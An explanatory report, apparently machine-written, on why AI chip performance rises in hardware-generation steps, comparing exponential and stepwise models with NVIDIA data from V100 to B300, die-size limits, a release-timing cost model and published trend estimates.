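# Why AI chip performance rises in hardware generations, and how well exponential trends describe it

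## Chip performance, hardware generations and the two models

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for matrix arithmetic, the multiplying and adding of large grids of numbers that makes up most of a neural network's work. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Makers release accelerators in hardware generations, which are families of chips that share one new design. The speed of a maker's leading chip hardly changes within a generation, then jumps when the next generation arrives. Since 2017, each jump has made NVIDIA's leading chip 2.3 to 3.2 times as fast, and the jumps have come roughly two to three years apart.

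Most forecasts smooth these generational jumps into an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year. Forecasters use that percentage to project AI training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model, because compute scales with chip speed multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, while chip speed has grown by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53.

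### What the speed figures measure

The usual measure of an accelerator's speed is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. A teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s) is a thousand teraFLOP/s.

Chip makers calculate the peak performance they publish rather than measuring it on a real program. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* shows the calculation for the V100, the 2017 chip in which NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction instead of handling the numbers one at a time. Each tensor core performs 128 operations per clock cycle, the chip has 640 tensor cores, and the clock runs at up to 1,455 million cycles a second. Multiplying these figures gives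 nearly 120 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA (2017) listed 120 in its first datasheet for the chip, and NVIDIA (2019) listed 125, which implies a clock of about 1,526 million cycles a second for the same 640 cores.

Training runs reach only part of a chip's peak performance. Epoch AI treats this share, called hardware utilisation, as a separate factor. Among the 22 models with usable estimates, it found that utilisation grew slightly, at about 1.1x per year, though the low end of the uncertainty range is no growth.

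Speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but allows more operations per second. According to NVIDIA's specifications, its 2020 chip, the A100, reaches 19.5 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) and 312 TFLOP/s on its tensor cores in either of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. With 8-bit whole numbers the rate doubles to 624 trillion operations per second, and with 4-bit whole numbers it doubles again.

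New generations tend to bring new number formats. According to NVIDIA, Volta's tensor cores used FP16, Ampere added BF16, Hopper added the 8-bit FP8, and Blackwell added the 4-bit NVFP4. Comparing each chip in its newest format therefore mixes gains from faster hardware with gains from coarser arithmetic. A V100 peaks at 125 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, and a Blackwell chip peaks at 10,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits, which is 80 times as fast. At 16 bits, the same Blackwell chip reaches 2,500 TFLOP/s, by NVIDIA's figures for its GB200 system, or 20 times the V100's speed. The remaining factor of four comes from the change of format.

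Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros that fall in a set pattern in the data. This feature, known as sparsity, doubles the headline speed, so chips should be compared by their "dense" speed, which excludes it. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet gives 1,979 TFLOP/s with sparsity at 16 bits, so the dense speed is half that, about 989. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a dense 2.25 PFLOP/s for the B200 beside a sparse 5 PFLOP/s for its successor, the B300, which wrongly makes the B300 look about twice as fast.

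### NVIDIA's chips from V100 to B300

The table lists the peak dense 16-bit tensor-core speeds of NVIDIA's leading data-centre chips. The release dates come from Epoch AI's hardware data. The speeds come from NVIDIA and are for the versions that mount directly on a server board. Plug-in cards can be slower; the H100 card, for example, reaches only about 756 TFLOP/s. The step is the factor by which speed rises over the previous chip, and the wait is the time between the two release dates. Both are original calculations from the other columns.

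| Chip | Generation | Release date | Peak dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Step (calculated) | Wait (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta | June 2017 | 125 | – | – |
| A100 | Ampere | May 2020 | 312 | 2.5× | 2.9 years |
| H100 | Hopper | September 2022 | 989 | 3.2× | 2.4 years |
| B200 | Blackwell | March 2024 | about 2,250 | 2.3× | 1.5 years |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | about 2,500 | 1.1× | 1.4 years |

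The B300's small step comes from comparing chips in different configurations. NVIDIA sells both the B200 and the B300 in eight-chip servers and in 72-chip racks, and runs them slightly faster in the racks. It lists the eight-chip servers at 36 PFLOP/s with sparsity for either chip, or 2,250 dense TFLOP/s per chip. It lists the racks at 360 PFLOP/s with sparsity for either chip, or 2,500 dense TFLOP/s per chip. In the same configuration, then, the B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* also reports that 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are unchanged and that only 4-bit speed and memory improved. Dense 4-bit speed rose from 10 to 15 PFLOP/s per chip, so whether the B300 counts as a step depends on the number format. At 16 bits, the table has four levels and three real steps, and the next step comes with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

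Performance stays nearly flat within a hardware generation. NVIDIA's H200, which Epoch AI dates to November 2024, has more memory than the H100 but the same 989 TFLOP/s. A late version of the V100, from November 2019, reached 130 TFLOP/s, a gain of 4% over the original after more than two years.

Other makers' chips partly fill the gaps between NVIDIA's generations. In Epoch AI's data, AMD's MI250X, at about 380 TFLOP/s, passed the A100 in November 2021, ten months before the H100. AMD's MI300X, at about 1,300 TFLOP/s, passed the H100 in December 2023. The record for the fastest chip from any maker therefore rises in more and smaller steps than NVIDIA's record alone.

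The waits between chips are less certain than the steps in performance, because a release date can mean an announcement or a delivery. NVIDIA (2020) announced the A100 on 14 May 2020 as already in full production and shipping, so either meaning gives about the same date. The gap was slightly longer for the V100, as HEXUS reported at its announcement that the first products would follow from the third quarter of 2017. The H100 took longer still. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, a news report for the hardware site AnandTech, wrote that the company revealed the chip in March 2022, planned it for the third quarter, and reached full production in September, with the first systems due in October.

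Blackwell had the longest gap. NVIDIA announced it in March 2024, and analysts told Fortune (2024) that production problems had delayed its release by at least a quarter. NVIDIA (2025) reported billions of dollars of Blackwell sales in the chip's first quarter, which ended on 26 January 2025.

Epoch AI dates the H100 by its production but the B200 by its announcement, which is why the table shows a wait of only 1.5 years between them. The wait from Hopper to Blackwell was two years between announcements, and between 2.0 and 2.3 years from the first H100 systems to the first quarter of Blackwell sales. Most of the apparent speedup in NVIDIA's releases after 2022 therefore comes from the inconsistent dating.

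### The exponential and the staircase as formulas

Let P(t) be the peak speed of the leading chip at time t, measured in years. The exponential fit is a straight line through the logarithm of speed:

log P(t) = a + bt

The logarithm is the natural logarithm. It turns equal ratios into equal distances, so growth by a constant percentage becomes a straight line, with level a at time zero and slope b. Speed grows by a factor of e^b each year, so the yearly growth rate is e^b − 1 and the doubling time is log 2 / b. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit performance across AI chips grows by 36% a year, so b is log 1.36, or 0.307, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.307, or about 2.3 years.

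The alternative is a piecewise-constant model, in which speed stays level within each period and jumps at breakpoints:

log P(t) = c_j, for t between breakpoint j and breakpoint j + 1

Here c_j is the log speed of generation j, and the breakpoints are the dates on which new generations arrive. The step k between two generations is e raised to the difference between their log speeds. This model needs seven numbers to describe the V100 through the B200, four log speeds and three dates, while the exponential needs two.

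Those extra numbers help the piecewise-constant model fit past data more closely, but they don't provide a forecast. After its last breakpoint, the model stays flat forever unless the forecaster adds a guess about the size of the next step and the wait before it. Assuming that each future step multiplies speed by k and that steps come w years apart implies an average slope of log k divided by w, which is the b of an exponential. The two models then give the same long-run growth and differ only in the speed they give between generations. Epoch AI, which uses exponentials to describe training compute, calls the assumption of exponential growth "more questionable" for chip speed because of the steps, and fitted a piecewise-constant model as a check.

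### How far the line can stray from the steps

If the steps are regular, the two models can disagree only by a limited amount. Suppose every generation multiplies speed by the same factor k and generations arrive at equal intervals. On a logarithmic scale, chip speeds then form a staircase in which every riser has height log k. The exponential trend is a straight line on that scale, and it can be drawn to cross each riser halfway up.

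On a log scale, the line is half of log k above the current chip's performance just before a jump, and half of log k below the new chip's performance just after it. The line then rises at a constant rate and crosses the new chip's level midway to the next jump. The gap is never more than half of log k, so the line is never off by more than a factor of √k.

For k = 2.5, that factor is about 1.58. If performance jumps from 1,000 to 2,500 TFLOP/s, the trend line is at about 1,580 on the day of the jump, which is 58% too high for the old chip and 37% too low for the new one. The error is smaller most of the time. Averaged over the full wait between chips, it is a quarter of log k on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a factor of 1.26.

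The trend line's worst error does not grow over time, provided that the steps keep their size and schedule. After ten generations, speed has risen nearly ten-thousandfold and the line is still within a factor of 1.6 of it. If a generation is late, speed stays flat while the line keeps rising, and a delay of d years multiplies the worst error by e^(bd). With growth of 36% a year, a one-year delay raises the worst error from a factor of 1.58 to 2.15.

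A longer record reduces the error in estimated growth rates. Measuring from just after one jump to just before another misses one step, while measuring from just before a jump to just after a later one counts one step too many. Either mistake shifts the estimated slope by log k divided by the length of the record. For k = 2.5, the shift is 0.31 a year over a three-year record, about as large as Epoch AI's slope of 0.307, and 0.09 a year over ten years.

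### Three meanings of "adequate"

A person who calls the exponential adequate may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim about an exponential trend line is that it gives the right average growth rate. This is true if the line's slope matches the average growth rate between the first and last levels of a stepped model. A forecaster can get this rate right and still be wrong about the speed of the best chip on almost every day.

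A stronger claim is that the line has the right timing, meaning that its value on any date matches the speed of the chips a buyer could get then. The square-root limit applies to this claim, and whether an error of up to 1.6 times is acceptable depends on the use. The line cannot be used to predict when the next generation will arrive, because it shows chips improving every day. In the summer of 2024, a rising curve would have put NVIDIA's best chip above its level of two years earlier, but NVIDIA had not yet sold any Blackwell chips and its customers were still receiving chips with the H100's 989 TFLOP/s.

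Neither formula supports the most ambitious claim, that the fit is a reason to expect growth to continue. The numbers a and b summarise what past generations achieved, and a perfect fit to four levels would be just as perfect if the fifth generation brought no gain. A small example is Blackwell Ultra. Extending the 16-bit trend to this release would have predicted a faster chip, but NVIDIA improved 4-bit arithmetic and memory instead. Any reason to expect continued growth has to come from what lets chip designers raise speed and what makes them release the gains together.

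## Engineering and commercial reasons why gains arrive together

A chip's circuits cannot change after manufacture. New software can use the chip better, and the maker can attach faster memory to later batches, but the number of transistors and the arithmetic they can do stay the same. Peak speed therefore rises only when a company designs a new chip and a factory can produce it. Progress in manufacturing, memory and circuit design may be gradual in the laboratory, but it reaches buyers through occasional new chips.

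### Manufacturing processes

NVIDIA designs its chips and pays a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, to make them. From the V100 to the B300, that foundry has been Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A foundry offers a manufacturing process, or node, a complete recipe for printing transistors at a certain density, together with rules that designers must follow. The recipe has hundreds of steps, and a weakness in any of them can ruin the chip, so the foundry has to qualify the whole process, which means proving that it reliably yields working chips, before customers can order in volume. Chip designers therefore can't use improvements to some of the steps until the rest of the process works with them.

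Chipmakers can take years to qualify new tools for production, even when the tools are ready. ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Its newest type, called High-NA, has already processed about 500,000 wafers, but chipmakers will probably need another two to three years to integrate it into full-scale production, according to Particle News' *ASML sets course beyond EUV with packaging tools as High-NA progresses*. ASML (2026) announced that TSMC intends to use the machines in high volume from 2030.

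Foundries also refine a process after its launch. TSMC makes Hopper chips on a version called 4N and Blackwell chips on a later one called 4NP. A chip already on sale gains little from a denser version, because its layout would have to change to use the extra density.

Process names overstate how much chips have shrunk. NVIDIA's chips went from 28 nanometres in 2012 to 4 nanometres in 2024, which sounds like a sevenfold shrink. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, considers the spacing of a chip's metal wires to be the dimension that matters. It shrank by slightly less than threefold, he said in a lecture at the National University of Singapore (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*).

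### Masks and design work

A lithography machine prints a pattern by shining light through a photomask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. The foundry builds a chip in layers, so each chip needs a set of masks. SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* explains that the masks are unique to each chip design, and that a foundry needs about ten weeks to take a 5-nanometre wafer through all the steps. Any change to the circuits therefore requires new masks and another ten weeks before the first chips come back for testing. A mask set costs the same however many wafers the foundry prints with it.

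The design work is a larger undertaking. Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. If we assume, for illustration, that a person-year costs $300,000, the labour alone comes to $900 million. *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2022) found that companies reported spending three or four years on their first accelerator and at least two or three on each successor, including the software needed to program it. Completing 3,000 person-years of work in two and a half years would take 1,200 people.

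Most of that effort goes into parts of the chip that do no arithmetic. Dally built a chip for genetics research with a student, and he said an engineer could write the code for its central calculation in an afternoon. The hard part, he said, was the memory system and the on-chip network around it. A new arithmetic circuit needs all of these surrounding parts, so adding one improvement costs a large share of what adding ten would. A company that finds a way to make its tensor cores 10% faster a year after a launch therefore has good reason to save it for the next chip.

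### The limit on die size

A die is the single piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. A lithography machine exposes the wafer one rectangular field at a time, and each die has to fit inside a field. The pattern on a standard mask, or reticle, measures 104 by 132 millimetres, and the machine's lenses reduce it fourfold, to 26 by 33 millimetres. The largest printable die is therefore 858 square millimetres, the reticle limit given in WikiChip's *Mask / Reticle*.

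NVIDIA's flagship chips have been close to this limit since 2017. The Next Platform gives the area of the P100 as 610 square millimetres (71% of the maximum) and that of its successor, the V100, as 815 (95%). The A100 measures 826 (96%) and the H100 814 (95%).

The move from the P100 to the V100 was the last in which NVIDIA could make the die much bigger. The V100 has 38% more transistors than the P100 on 34% more area, so transistor density rose only about 3%. Once a die is full-sized, a designer who wants many more transistors has to wait for a denser process or join several dies. Foundries introduce denser processes on their own schedule, and designers can only add whole dies, so both routes raise the transistor count in jumps.

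NVIDIA built Blackwell from two dies of nearly the maximum size in one package because TSMC's process could not fit substantially more transistors into the same area, according to a magazine article carried by Readly (2024). By NVIDIA's figures, the link between the dies carries 10 terabytes a second. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point out that some NVIDIA boards from 2012 to 2015 already carried several dies, but a relatively slow switch connected them. Blackwell's faster link lets programmers treat the two dies as one GPU.

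Smaller dies would be cheaper because each defect would ruin less silicon. Hutcheson (2025) argues in *The Nvidia versus AMD AI Chiplet Battle* that NVIDIA accepts the extra cost of larger dies because it designs for maximum performance, while AMD designs for cost.

The limit on die size will soon tighten for some chips. High-NA machines print finer features but expose only half the field, or 429 square millimetres, because ASML doubled the magnification in one direction (Van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). To make a die of today's size, foundries would have to stitch two exposures together. ASML and TSMC plan to remove this constraint with masks twice as wide, but they expect production to be ready for them only by 2033.

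The jumps between generations may get smaller as packages hold more dies, because going from one die to two doubles the silicon, while going from eight to ten adds only a quarter. *Chips getting bigger and bigger* (chippub) reports that TSMC plans to mass-produce packages with about ten large computing dies in 2028.

### Memory, number formats and the rest of the system

A new memory standard may have to wait for a new chip if it doesn't fit the existing chip well enough. NVIDIA's accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. NVIDIA was able to pair the HBM3e version with its existing Hopper design, and sold the result as the H200. The next version, HBM4, doubles the width of the connection, so a processor built for the narrower connection could not use it fully. NVIDIA describes new memory controllers for HBM4 on its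 Rubin chip.

Hardware support for a new number format comes only with a new chip. A tensor core multiplies 8-bit floating-point (FP8) numbers quickly only if it contains circuits for them, and NVIDIA could not add those circuits to the A100s it had already sold.

Designers also have a reason to improve arithmetic and memory together. If they speed up the arithmetic alone, the chip spends more of its time waiting for data. Dally described GPU design as a choice of ratios between arithmetic and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data, with parts of the chip idle whenever a program needs a different ratio. Even so, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the memory bandwidth of AI chips had doubled about every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for computing speed.

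Rubin combines several improvements in one release. It has 336 billion transistors to Blackwell's 208 billion, nearly three times the memory bandwidth, and twice the bandwidth to other GPUs. Its dense 4-bit speed for training is 35 PFLOP/s, up from 10. NVIDIA designed it alongside five other new chips, including a central processor and networking chips, and sells them as one system, which can ship only when every part is ready.

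### More transistors or faster ones

The size of each step depends on how many transistors a chip has and how much arithmetic it does per transistor. The table below separates these two factors. The V100's transistor count comes from The Next Platform, the A100's from NVIDIA (2020), and the other two from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. The last four columns are original calculations that use the dense 16-bit speeds given earlier. In each row, the two factors on the right multiply to give the step.

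| Chip | Transistors (billion) | TFLOP/s per billion transistors | Step in speed | Factor from transistor count | Factor from speed per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 21.1 | 5.9 | – | – | – |
| A100 | 54.2 | 5.8 | 2.50× | 2.57× | 0.97× |
| H100 | 80 | 12.4 | 3.17× | 1.48× | 2.15× |
| B200 | 208 | 10.8 | 2.28× | 2.60× | 0.88× |

Over the whole period, speed rose 18-fold and the transistor count rose 9.9-fold, so speed per transistor rose 1.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the higher transistor count accounts for 79% of the growth in speed. That share varied widely between generations, and all of the gain in speed per transistor came with the H100.

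The A100's step came from TSMC's much denser 7-nanometre process, which let NVIDIA fit 2.6 times as many transistors as the V100 had on a die only 1.4% larger. NVIDIA groups its tensor cores into clusters called streaming multiprocessors. The A100 has 108 of these clusters, 1.35 times the V100's 80, and each does twice as much 16-bit tensor arithmetic per clock cycle. The published speeds imply that the clock slowed by about 8%, so the overall step was 1.35 × 2 × 0.92, or about 2.5-fold.

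The H100 added fewer transistors, and more of its performance gain came from design and clock speed. It has 132 clusters, 1.22 times as many as the A100. According to Wccftech, its tensor cores do twice as much per cycle, and a higher clock speed adds 30%. The product of these three factors is 3.2.

NVIDIA also allocated the two chips' transistors differently. It enlarged the level 2 cache, a large on-chip memory, from 6 to 40 megabytes in the A100 but only to 50 in the H100, which left more of the H100's new transistors for other uses. NVIDIA also leaves some clusters on each die switched off. According to Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, the A100 uses 108 of its 128 clusters and the H100 uses 132 of 144. A larger share of the H100's transistors can therefore contribute to its speed.

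Most of Blackwell's gain in 16-bit speed came from the second die. Each B200 die runs at about 1,125 TFLOP/s, only 14% more than an H100, or 26% more in the faster rack configuration. Each die also has 30% more transistors than the H100. The H100 was already at 95% of the maximum die area, so a B200 die can be at most about 5% larger, and transistor density must have risen by at least 23%. The Readly article therefore somewhat understates the improvement from the new process. The additional transistors did little for 16-bit speed, probably because NVIDIA used many of them for 4-bit arithmetic and the link between the dies.

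These figures also suggest that new chip designs are the most general cause of the steps, since every step had one but only some had a much denser manufacturing process. Speed rose greatly from the P100 to the V100 and from the H100 to the B200, even though the process changed little in either case.

### Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain

Dally's own account of where NVIDIA's gains came from covers a longer period. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), presented at the annual Hot Chips engineering conference, compares the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion, a gain of just over 1,000 times. The comparison uses the fastest suitable format for each chip, which is 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X and 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity on the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to Blackwell at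 4 bits, for a gain of about 5,000 times. The share column and the totals in this table are this report's own calculations.

| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | Share of the growth on a log scale | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× |
| Second die | – | – | 2× |
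| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× |

Halving the number of bits in two numbers cuts the work of multiplying them to about a quarter, because the circuit combines every digit of one with every digit of the other. According to Dally's slides, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 16-bit one uses 1.1, both on an older 45-nanometre process.

Complex instructions save energy by spreading a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. Before a GPU calculates, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules. A single multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. The tensor-core instruction introduced with Volta performs 128 operations at once and uses 110 picojoules for the arithmetic, which cuts the overhead to 22% by Dally's figures. In NVIDIA's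 current GPUs it is about 11%.

The split depends on how the gains are counted. A different article from The Next Platform divides the same thousandfold gain into 4× from precision, 100× from architecture and 2.5× from process and clock speed. The factor of 4 follows from the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the speed, applied twice to go from 32 bits to 8. Dally's figure of 16× also includes the energy saved by using shorter numbers. The manufacturing process contributes the same small part in both accounts.

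Dally credits the process with a smaller part of the gain than the importance of transistor counts in the previous table would suggest, because he measures the process by performance per watt. Transistor counts rose 11-fold, from 7.1 billion in the Kepler chip of 2012 to 80 billion in the H100, while he credits the process with 2.5×. A denser process supplied the transistors for the tensor cores, but he counts the resulting speed under instructions and number formats. The two tables divide the same progress differently, so their factors cannot be combined.

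The breakdown helps explain why performance rises in steps, because its largest items are single inventions, each introduced in a particular generation. In Dally's chart, for example, performance rises 5.9-fold from the P100 to the V100, the first chip with tensor cores. Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, writes that each new processor needs new ingredients that engineers must invent and validate.

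Inventions of this kind can also run out. Del Sozzo and colleagues find it implausible that number formats will keep shrinking as they have. Dally conceded that the easy reductions are over and that the step after 4 bits will be harder. He still expects several more doublings to be possible, partly because coding methods can store a value in less than one bit on average.

### What improves between generations

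NVIDIA's mid-generation chips show that progress continues while 16-bit speed stays flat. The H200 has the same 132 clusters as the H100, so its peak speed did not rise. But Lynskey lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory, up from 80, and 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, up from 3.35. A language model generating text needs a lot of data from memory for each word but relatively little arithmetic, so it can run considerably faster on the H200. The 43% gain in bandwidth over the 2.2 years between the chips equals 18% a year, by this report's own calculation. Epoch AI's doubling time of 4.1 years for memory bandwidth implies the same rate. A trend line for memory bandwidth would therefore have described the H200 well, unlike one for 16-bit speed.

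The B300 has the same 208 billion transistors as the B200 and is made on the same process. Its 50% gain in dense 4-bit speed came partly from reducing performance in other formats. The table in Tom's Hardware shows 8-bit integer speed falling from 4.5 to 0.3 quadrillion operations per second, and 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, also became slower. Power consumption rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Chips normally run twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, but Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate a ratio of about 3.1 for the B300.

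Software adds gains that don't appear in chip specifications. Dally reported that new software had made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years on MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks. That gain is as large as the hardware gain from the V100 to the A100, but it is the best result from a group of tests. The software also only brings programs closer to the chip's peak speed, without raising that peak.

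NVIDIA improved what it could change cheaply, such as memory and software, and devoted more of a fixed number of transistors to the number format in demand. These changes do not mean that 16-bit speed rose between generations, but buyers whose work depends on memory or 4-bit arithmetic saw smaller, more frequent gains than the record of 16-bit speed suggests.

### A simple model of release timing

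The fixed cost of a new chip gives a company a reason to wait, and the growing gap between its current chip and the best one it could make gives it a reason to release. A small model, derived here for illustration, balances the two. It needs four quantities:

- T is the number of years between generations.
- F is the fixed cost of a generation, including design and masks.
- g is the underlying growth, meaning how much the natural logarithm of achievable speed rises each year.
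- V is the value to the company, per year, of having a chip one unit faster on that logarithmic scale.

On the day of its release, a chip is as fast as the company can make it. After t years it lags behind what is possible by gt, and just before the next release by gT. The average lag is half of that, gT/2, so the company loses VgT/2 a year by selling an outdated chip. Spreading the fixed cost over the interval adds F/T a year. The total yearly cost is

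C(T) = F/T + VgT/2

A short interval makes the first term large, and a long interval makes the second term large. Setting the derivative, −F/T² + Vg/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

T = √(2F/(gV))

Quadrupling V halves the best interval, and quadrupling F doubles it. The formula has the same form as the economic order quantity, a 1913 formula for how much stock a shop should order when each delivery has a fixed charge and storage costs money. Here, a chip generation corresponds to a delivery, and the lag in speed corresponds to the storage cost.

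In this model, each generation raises the logarithm of speed by gT and arrives T years after the last, so the average slope of the trend line is g regardless of F and V. A richer market makes the steps smaller and more frequent but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, unless the company also spends the extra money on speeding up research. An exponential fit therefore estimates g, but it leaves out the costs and sales that the timing of releases depends on.

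Total cost also rises slowly as a company moves away from the best interval between releases. Waiting three years when two would be best raises it by only 8%, and waiting twice as long as is best raises it by 25%. A company can therefore move a release by a few months to suit a foundry or a customer at little cost, so release dates are hard to predict even for someone who knows F, g and V.

By a rough estimate, design labour alone cannot explain two-year waits. Speed rose 18-fold between the V100 and the B200, which puts g at about 0.4 a year. If F is $1 billion, slightly more than the labour estimate above, two years is the best interval only if V is $1.25 billion. A doubling of speed would then be worth less than $900 million a year to NVIDIA. That is hard to believe, because the company sold billions of dollars' worth of Blackwell chips in their first quarter of sales. If V were $10 billion,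 the best interval would be about eight and a half months, and a generation would have to cost $8 billion to make two years best. Masks, test chips, software and new server designs add costs beyond labour, but it is more likely that something other than cost sets the minimum wait.

### NVIDIA's move to yearly releases

In 2024 NVIDIA moved from releasing a new data-centre chip about every two years to releasing one every year. This appears to fit the model well, because demand for AI chips had grown enormously and a fourfold rise in V would halve the interval between releases. If the cost of a generation had also doubled, halving the interval would have required an eightfold rise in V.

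The chips fit the model less well. If NVIDIA had only halved the interval, each yearly release should bring half the old step on a logarithmic scale, so a 2.5-fold gain every two years would become a 1.6-fold gain every year. Instead, the B300 brought no gain at 16 bits in the same configuration. The major designs still arrived about two years apart, with Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and NVIDIA's new schedule added a refresh between them. A refresh reuses most of an existing design, so it has a much lower F. To capture this, the model would need a separate interval for each kind of release.

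The model's first omission is design time. If a successor takes at least two or three years, as the companies in Reuther and colleagues' survey reported, releasing an entirely new design every year requires two or three teams working in parallel. By Dally's estimate, that would occupy about 3,000 people continuously. Each team would also have to settle much of its design before customers had used the previous chip. A rich company can pay for the additional teams, but it can't as easily shorten the work on any one chip by spending more.

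The model also treats g as steady progress, but a new process or memory standard becomes available on a particular date. A company that releases a chip just before that date misses the gain for a whole generation, so it may do better to wait for the foundry's new process even when the formula gives a shorter interval.

Competition also affects when a company releases a chip. The formula assumes that an outdated chip loses value smoothly, but customers may switch suppliers when a competitor's chip is faster. AMD's MI300X, for example, was faster than Nvidia's chips at 16 bits from December 2023 until Blackwell. A company may release a chip earlier to avoid losing customers this way. It also has reasons to wait, because buyers who expect a better chip within a year may put off orders, and each new generation takes sales from the one before it.

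## Trend regressions on chip datasheets

A datasheet is a chip maker's published specification sheet. To estimate the slope b of the exponential fit, researchers collect peak speeds from many datasheets and fit the line by least squares, which minimizes its total squared distance from the points.

Researchers using this method have reported growth rates from about 20% to 69% a year. Most of the spread comes from differences in which chips they include and which arithmetic they count. Over a five-year forecast, those choices matter more than whether the forecaster models the steps between hardware generations.

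### The main estimates

An early Epoch AI study combined two datasets to compare the 32-bit speed of 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, released between 2006 and 2021. Speed doubled every 2.31 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.14 to 2.51 years. It doubled every 2.00 years among the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, and every 2.69 years among the 57 top performers, chosen month by month. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had bought better GPUs over time, which would make the machine-learning trend steeper even if the hardware itself was not improving faster.

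Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 accelerators commonly used for machine learning, released from 2010 onwards. It again found a doubling time of 2.3 years for 32-bit performance. A bootstrap, which refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the chips, gave a range of 2.1 to 2.6 years. Only eight of the chips had a 16-bit tensor-core speed, so Epoch AI fitted no trend to those speeds. It treated the move from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores as an extra gain of about eightfold on average.

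Epoch AI's hardware database has since grown to more than 180 accelerators. It includes a GPU or TPU if someone has used it to train a notable model, if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or if the maker clearly built it for that purpose. The current estimate of 36% annual performance growth at 16 bits comes from this database.

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. They collected data on all 102 released from 2007 to 2025 and found that dense 16-bit speed grew 62.3% a year. They also picked a top GPU for each year, ranking chips by their average speed at 16, 32 and 64 bits and excluding any without a published price. Growth across these 18 chips was 68.7% a year.

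The last column of the table and the yearly rates in the first two rows are original calculations from the growth rates and doubling times.

| Source | Sample | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early study | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 35% | 2.31 years | 4.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 35% | 2.3 years | 4.5× |
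| Epoch AI, current | Accelerators from all makers | 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years | 4.7× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, joined series | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 11.3× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Top NVIDIA GPU of each year, 18 chips | 16-bit, joined series | 68.7% | 1.32 years | 13.7× |

Epoch AI has also published two other growth rates. When it launched the database, with just over 100 chips, it estimated that raw operations per second grew about 20% a year, and it counted tensor cores and shorter number formats as additional gains. Its *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that "raw machine learning performance per chip" has grown by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year (60%) since 2015. That is close to the rate for all 102 NVIDIA GPUs and far above Epoch AI's 36% estimate.

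### Ordinary cores and tensor cores in one series

NVIDIA's chips since Volta have had tensor cores alongside ordinary GPU cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine speeds from both in one series, which follows the fastest way to do 16-bit work on each chip. Chips up to 2015 had no 16-bit circuits, so the series uses their 32-bit speed on ordinary cores. It then uses 16-bit speed on ordinary cores for the P100 of 2016 and tensor-core speed from the V100 of 2017 onwards.

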